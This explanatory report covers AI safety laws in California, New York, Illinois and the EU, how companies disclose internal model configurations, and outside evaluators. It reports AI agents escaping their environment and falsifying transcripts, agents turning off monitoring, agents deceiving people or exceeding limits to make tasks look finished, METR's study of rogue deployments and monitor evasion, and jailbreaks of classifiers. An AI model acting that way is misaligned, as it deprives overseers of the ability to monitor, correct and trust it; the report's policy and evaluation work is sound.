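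## What does the law require companies to disclose?

California's AI safety law and its counterparts in New York and Illinois deal with catastrophic risk. They require developers to publish a safety plan and a report on each major release, but most of what companies tell the state about internal use stays confidential. What a company must disclose about a riskier mode therefore depends on who uses it and on whether the company thinks the mode differs enough from the model it has already described. OpenAI measured and published how much harder Astra is to monitor than its predecessor, although no provision of California's law specifically requires such a figure.

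### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

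A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. The public can therefore read a company's policy on internal use but may not learn which models it covers.

When a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. To "deploy" means to make a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A model that only the company's staff use therefore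 needs no public report. The exception for development probably also covers the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological classifiers were off.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public can't obtain these summaries because they are exempt from the state's public records law. Under this wording, a company that never assessed its helpful-only model would have nothing to summarise, although it could still be violating its own framework if the framework promised an assessment.

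Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Only four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Three are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it.

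The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify only under the part on deception. Nobody reported deaths or injuries. However, the agents escaped their environment and falsified parts of some transcripts during a test of hacking skill that wasn't designed to make them deceive OpenAI. It is debatable whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Outsiders also couldn't use a public records request to find out whether OpenAI had filed an incident report, because these reports are exempt. From 2027, the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

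Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, but statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

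SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It prohibits developers from silencing or punishing these employees when they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague who has authority over them or can investigate the problem. The protection doesn't cover reports to journalists, so it wouldn't extend to what employees told Axios in November about unreleased models. An engineer who uses a helpful-only model for coding and notices something alarming may not be covered either, but California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of violations.

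Large developers must also offer a channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them even without the report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The final version is much closer to California's SB 53 than the original was. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it now covers the same models as SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it defines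 large developers by revenue instead of computation.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in requiring faster reports and letting a regulator make further rules. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. IRMI, a publisher of insurance research, notes that reports must state whether the incident involved internal use, as they must in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system and can adopt regulations, so it could clarify which changes to a model require a new report without waiting for the legislature. As in California, the attorney general enforces the law, and private individuals can't sue under it.

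The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, copies much of SB 53, including its thresholds, permitted redactions, whistleblower protections and confidential summaries on internal use. Most provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Unlike the other two laws, the act also requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries.

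Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including the full text of anything the company has redacted. The company may require the auditor to read it on site and take no copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

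An audit could reveal a poorly documented mode. The auditor could compare the company's records of internal models with its summaries to the state, or ask why the company thought a new mode didn't need a report. But the audit checks compliance, and the act doesn't require the auditor to test any model. A company that had followed its own framework could pass while knowing little about what its helpful-only variant can do.

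Illinois also requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover the incident. Because the Illinois deadline depends on the facts a company knew, a company would probably benefit less there from saying, as OpenAI did, that its leaders hadn't grasped the significance of the early signals. The event would still have to meet Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same as California's.

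From 2027, a large developer must also register by filing a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but the act doesn't require a list of models, which limits the statement's use to outsiders. The maximum penalty for breaking the act's main duties is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

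### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's rules come closer to requiring companies to list a model's configurations, though mostly for the regulator rather than the public. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary *Code of Practice* that providers can sign to show how they meet these duties, which apply whether or not they sign.

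Signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report when they put a model on the European market. The report describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It also describes the versions on the market or in use, and how their safeguards and risks differ. If the public can use the model, this description should also cover an internal helpful-only variant. This system is much harder to apply to a model that never reaches the European market.

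Under the code, companies should also give independent evaluators access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if there is one. The code allows exceptions for models that are about as safe as one already assessed. The AI Office can therefore learn about a risky configuration from both the company and outside evaluators.

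The public gets much less information, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. They report serious incidents to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under the code, they also agree not to retaliate against staff who take concerns about systemic risk to the AI Office.

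The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information from a provider and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than the American states can seek for a single violation.

### The four configurations under each regime

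Suppose the invented company from earlier is large enough for all four regimes to apply and sells its model in Europe. Mode A is the public default, mode B uses more computation, mode C gives vetted users the model without its cyber classifiers, and mode D is the helpful-only variant for staff.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public report at release | Public report at release | Public report; audit of compliance from 2028 | Report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
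| B | New public report only if "substantially modified"; text unclear | Probably the same, but the new office could make a rule | Same test as California; auditor can question the company's decision | Described to the AI Office as a version |
| C | Counts as deployed; new public report only if "substantially modified" | Probably the same | Same test as California | Described to the AI Office, with its different safeguards |
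| D | No public report; confidential summary of any risk assessment | Probably the same | Same as California; auditor can see relevant records | Described to the AI Office; evaluators may get access |

C counts as deployed in California and Illinois because its vetted users are third parties who use it for their own security work. Illinois also exempts research access, but only when the main purpose is to study the model itself. That exemption wouldn't seem to cover a biologist who uses a less restricted model to study a disease.

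California's SB 53 has additional exceptions that can cover government versions of models. The law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Under a contract for something like Claude Gov, a developer could therefore lawfully withhold details that it would have to publish for a commercial release.

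### When is a model "substantially modified"?

Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act defines the term. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The company in effect writes its own test, though it can face a penalty for not following it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they may not have a written test.

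Switching off a classifier could reasonably count as modifying the model. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its input how to generate outputs, and removing a classifier changes which requests that system answers. The report the law requires is also meant to cover catastrophic risk, and removing a biology classifier could affect that risk more than months of further training.

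The argument against treating a model as modified when a classifier is switched off relies on the law's definition of a *frontier* model. The definition counts the computation a developer used for the original training and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the weights, which suggests that the drafters had further training in mind, and switching off a classifier requires no training. This seems the more natural reading of the definition, but the text doesn't say that a modification has to change the weights.

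Modes that add computation are even harder to fit into the law, because the threshold counts only computation used in training, and Pro modes use more computation when they answer. Switching on Pro improved OpenAI's biochemistry score far more than the move to GPT-5.5 had, yet a company could have to report on the new version and not on the mode.

The EU code deals with computation more directly. It treats a material change in capabilities as a reason to update the model report, and its examples include further training, new tools and using more computation to produce an answer. The company still has to judge whether the change is material.

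American law is clearer when a company has trained the model further. GPT-6 Cyber has different weights and limits from Astra, so it is much more likely to count as a substantially modified version than GPT-Rosalind-6, which shares Astra's weights. OpenAI published an addendum on Rosalind-6 anyway, so a company may disclose a mode even when the law doesn't clearly require it.

The ban on misleading statements provides some protection when no new report is due. If a company claimed that its model couldn't help with a kind of attack while knowing that its Pro mode could, a court might find the claim misleading. But the ban applies to what a company says, so a company that says nothing specific about Pro runs less risk than one that makes a careless reassurance.

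### The first dispute under SB 53

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that the company had broken its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that the framework required special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

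OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify the meaning. It was confident it had complied with SB 53.

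Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find the wording ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company must choose its own safety plan, communicate honestly about it and follow it, but can change it when necessary.

OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also indirect. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international tests of how well models complete tasks on their own. That makes OpenAI's confidence harder to accept, but a high rank on such tests doesn't show that a model had reached the level of autonomy OpenAI meant in its framework.

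The dispute is about whether a company can decide what its framework means when it releases a model. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. If OpenAI only explained what its framework had always meant, it didn't need to change the framework, but if it narrowed the duty, publishing the new interpretation in a system card might not have been enough. The allegation remains unproven, and the attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

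### California and other states against OpenAI

In response to the attack on Hugging Face, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI on August 3, 2026, about its having run the models without the usual cyber classifiers. In the letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), they told the company to preserve its records on the unreleased model, earlier incidents and any staff complaints about safeguards. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop testing advanced exploitation until it could show that it could run the tests safely. A pause would also stop OpenAI from measuring how skilled its models are at advanced exploitation.

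California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September. The inquiry soon grew to include other incidents and risks involving the company's models, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A subpoena isn't a finding that a company broke the law, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes. The same article reports that Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight.

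Of the cases so far, California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, bears most directly on undisclosed differences between public and internal configurations. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them when it trains and experiments with models. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw these experiments, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped.

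The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. An unfair competition claim in California can draw on violations of other statutes, so a violation of SB 53 could still support the claim. But under the older laws, the state doesn't have to show that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, or that an internal research model needed a public report. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

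Bonta's office and OpenAI disagree about how open the company has been. The office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those cases. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint says OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office thinks the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

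OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, and notified the organisations affected. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic's break-ins support the point that other developers have had similar failures, but they don't refute the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its oversight. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

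Companies may also conclude from the case that candour makes them easier to sue. Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. But the complaint also treats OpenAI's alleged lack of transparency as part of the wrongdoing, so silence offers no clear protection. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, but it doesn't give companies immunity for facts they publish voluntarily.

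### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles in which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

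The accord extends the idea of outside audits nationwide more than a year before Illinois requires them, and includes Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company. But nobody can fine a company for breaking it. The Illinois act sets rules for auditor independence, requires the company to publish the findings and allows penalties if it doesn't. As described in these accounts, the accord doesn't commit the companies to telling the public about internal models or less restricted modes.

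A company that falsely claims in public to have kept its promises could still violate SB 53, which prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A false claim to have working internal controls might qualify. The accord is unlikely to replace the state incident-reporting rules. California and Illinois can let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if its standards for incident reports are at least equivalent to the state's. For Illinois, it must also require equivalent independent audits.

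The state laws may not last in their current form. CBS News reports that Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An order alone doesn't normally override a state statute, but Congress could, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

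## What should be disclosed, to whom, and how can it be checked?

Even if the state laws survive, companies will decide most of what the public learns about their internal models and less restricted modes. Researchers have measured how much companies publish, and others have proposed what companies should report.

### What the transparency indices measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. In the December 2025 edition the average was 40, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had added indicators and companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that individual developers became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Because each company gets a single score based on its flagship model, the score can't show whether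 the company documented a helpful-only variant or a high-computation mode.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) instead covers what happens after release. The organisation reviewed more than 150 publications to see how well 13 organisations share usage data, research on social effects, reports of incidents and policy violations, and user feedback. It found that the leading companies had made significant progress on usage data, but most of the field had made only limited progress on reporting incidents. The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI, but doesn't know how common harms or serious incidents are. None of the four kinds of sharing involves saying which configurations exist, so a company could do well on all of them without mentioning a riskier mode.

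### Two proposals for internal models

Charnock and colleagues list what a company should report about models that do privileged tasks, such as AI research. They sort the disclosures into four categories and prioritize one from each, because they expect these four to bring large benefits with little burden or risk.

| Category | Examples of what a company would report | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on a few public tests; share of internal computation | How the model's abilities differ from those of public models |
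| Usage | Kinds of task; how long the model works without human direction | Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safety mitigations | Attempts to defeat the safeguards; results on misalignment and monitorability | Which safeguards are in place |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how often policies are reviewed | Which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and its planned response |

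Under the first priority, outsiders would have learned that Anthropic's Model 2 was ahead of its public models. Charnock and colleagues concede that the figure for the priority on human review could expose gaps in oversight and might belong in private reports, so the public may not see it at all.

They also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has running and how long each has run, but gave these questions a lower priority. That is a serious omission for anyone worried about undisclosed modes, because good answers about the models a company chooses to describe don't reveal whether it has others.

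Maheshwari and colleagues, in a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want companies to write a risk report whenever they start using a "substantially more capable or riskier model" internally. The company would have to give facts about the model and argue that using it is safe. The word "riskier" could cover a model that is no more capable but has had its classifiers removed. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after any significant change in how a company uses its internal models, which covers that case less clearly.

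The IAPS guide generally limits the report to the most capable or highest-risk internal model. This keeps the report short but could leave out a second risky configuration. Charnock and colleagues include every model that does privileged tasks, even if the public can also use it. But their proposal might not cover a helpful-only model that the company only tests, since that model does no privileged tasks. Neither proposal is designed for a high-computation mode or a version for vetted customers, unless the company's own staff also use it.

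The proposals differ less on timing. Charnock and colleagues want a report after each significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They prefer this to a chapter in a system card, which would come out only when the company released something. In their account of the IAPS approach, a company updates its report when a change undermines its previous argument for safety, and the update's length depends on how much the risk has grown. If little has changed, a quarterly report can mostly confirm the last one.

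A fixed schedule alone would miss a lot. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the announcement. If a company reported every 90 days and began using such a model on a random date, the chance of a report falling within those six weeks would be

42 ÷ 90 ≈ 47%

A duty to report significant changes would close this gap, but it depends on the company to notice the change and call it significant.

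### A public summary and private detail

Both proposals recommend different disclosures for different audiences. Charnock and colleagues suggest a general public report, redacted where necessary, and a more detailed private one for regulators and trusted evaluators. For example, a company could tell auditors immediately which family an internal model belongs to and tell the public after a short delay. The IAPS guide recommends sending indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators.

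Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends a similar division. The company writes that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows more to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch violations. Describing the training will rarely help an attacker, though describing a monitor might, so this distinction answers the objection that disclosure helps attackers fairly well. Companies can also strengthen their safeguards by showing them to a few outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to evade the filters with ciphers,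 and the companies used these findings to improve their safeguards.

Keeping information from rivals is harder because the same evaluators may work with several companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture from evaluators for this reason. METR's team at Anthropic also works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak, but withholding the architecture makes it harder to check for the kind of design that worried people about Astra.

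Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate what their reports would cost. They expect most of the expense at the start, when a company has to draw up an inventory of its internal models. A company that finds this difficult probably needs the inventory. Once it has one, it could reuse its test results and the confidential summaries it already has to submit to California.

Tiered disclosure does less to address the worry that a duty to report will discourage companies from looking for problems. A confidential review spares a company some embarrassment, but a regulator can still act on what it reads. Requiring companies to say what they haven't tested would help. A developer that got a bad result would then have to lie to make it seem that it hadn't run the test, and a developer that had avoided a test would have to admit it.

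Partnership on AI also objects that private disclosure can't create public trust by itself. That seems right, but private access can improve public disclosure. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about models automating AI research. It then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It included an appendix on how the two reviews differed, so readers could see that an outsider had examined the argument and that the argument had changed.

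### Why a list of modes is hard to check

Nobody can confirm from the public service alone that a company's list of modes is complete, because customers can reach only the configurations the company sends their requests to. Customers can show that the list is incomplete by finding an unlisted mode, but no number of failed searches can rule out a mode that only staff can use.

Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later hold a written claim against them. This gives some protection against lying, but it doesn't help when a company is wrong about its own systems, as Anthropic was about the classifiers on its contractor platforms.

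An evaluator inside the company has access to more evidence. They could compare the list with records of who has permission to run which model, ask staff what they use, and check whether the listed configurations account for all the computation.

Each of these checks can fail. The invented company's configuration D did only about 2% of the tasks. If every task used the same amount of computation, an evaluator who accounted for the company's computation to within 3% could miss D completely. Permission records would be more likely to reveal D, as long as it had its own entry instead of sharing A's.

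### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside look at internal models so far. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how staff used the models.

METR examined whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also examined whether the agents would try and whether safeguards would stop them.

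The assessment measured capability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions.

The evidence on the agents' motives came from incidents, including some that the companies had reported privately. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work or make it look finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

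The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. During the three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring, the METR researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also read his notes and brainstorming, they would have caught him almost immediately. The same attack would therefore be very difficult for a model that has to write out its reasoning.

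METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR's conclusion was about what agents could hide from a company that was actively investigating them. The early signs of trouble at OpenAI in May, the month METR published, didn't lead to an investigation that stopped the agents, so their attack in July doesn't contradict that conclusion.

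The assessment has other limits. It covered February and March 2026, before Astra, so METR's finding that the companies' best models needed written reasoning for long chains of thought may not hold for later designs. Some of the evidence was the companies' own statements, such as their claim that they hadn't deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Access to each company's most capable models also doesn't necessarily reveal all of its modes. METR still thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model at release. Regular assessments would also suit modes that have no release date.

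### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it by giving evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have since let evaluators in, but on very different terms.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do good work, but it's a poor example of an independent evaluator.

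The arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, is much stronger. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

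Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and only the second and third let evaluators publish without its approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the first level while it reviews the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. So Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing on a subject where the public has particular reason to want an outside view, though it has said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

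### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced four evaluators on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls their assessments pilots, and each evaluator has a separate question to answer.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
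| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a broader test of monitoring is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

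ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says evaluators can get model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. This is more than outsiders usually see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, for the Hugging Face investigation, two METR staff and a colleague from another organisation first got two days on site, and six in total. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the difference in time is real.

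The evaluators' access still falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can freely interview only employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

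Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it affected the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers can at least tell where the evidence is incomplete.

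The restrictions on Transluce matter most for internal modes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent insights for the public, but thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It also objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. It reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who worked on the Hugging Face investigation with METR, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees wary of talking to evaluators.

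By the end of November, Anthropic had largely kept its promise in METR's case, except on architecture, and OpenAI had begun a narrower effort than Altman had described. None of OpenAI's four assessments, as announced, includes a search for unlisted modes. METR's team at Anthropic probably has enough access to attempt such a search.

### An entry for configuration D

A disclosure about D, the invented company's helpful-only model for its own staff, could fit on one page. In the entry below, the regulator receives the public column and its own, and the evaluator can see the whole entry. The figures are invented and follow the earlier example.

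| | Public | Regulator | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A variant of A without refusal training; not for sale | Date staff began using it | The model itself and its training records |
| Use | Coding and safety research; about 2% of the combined tasks of A and D | 20,000 tasks a month; share of its changes to training that experts review | Full records of the tasks |
| Access | Approved staff only | Number and roles of staff; signs of insider misuse | Permission records, to compare with the company's figures |
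| Capability | Knows about as much as A but answers harmful requests | Detailed biology and cyber results | Freedom to repeat the tests and add new ones |
| Safeguards | Monitoring of every task; limited network access | Which monitors run, and their known weaknesses | Permission to try to defeat them |
| Serious failures last month | Ten, of which monitors stopped nine | An account of each | Logs, to look for failures the monitors missed |
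| Not tested | Tasks that last several days; groups of agents | Reasons, and dates for planned tests | Freedom to run these tests first |
| Outside check | Who checked the entry, what they couldn't see, and whether they looked for unlisted modes | The evaluator's full report | Private interviews with staff |

The public column covers what a safety report on A would leave out, but contains nothing that would help someone steal D or evade its monitors. If the evaluator didn't look for unlisted modes, the entry should include that fact, because readers might otherwise assume that A, B, C and D are the only modes.
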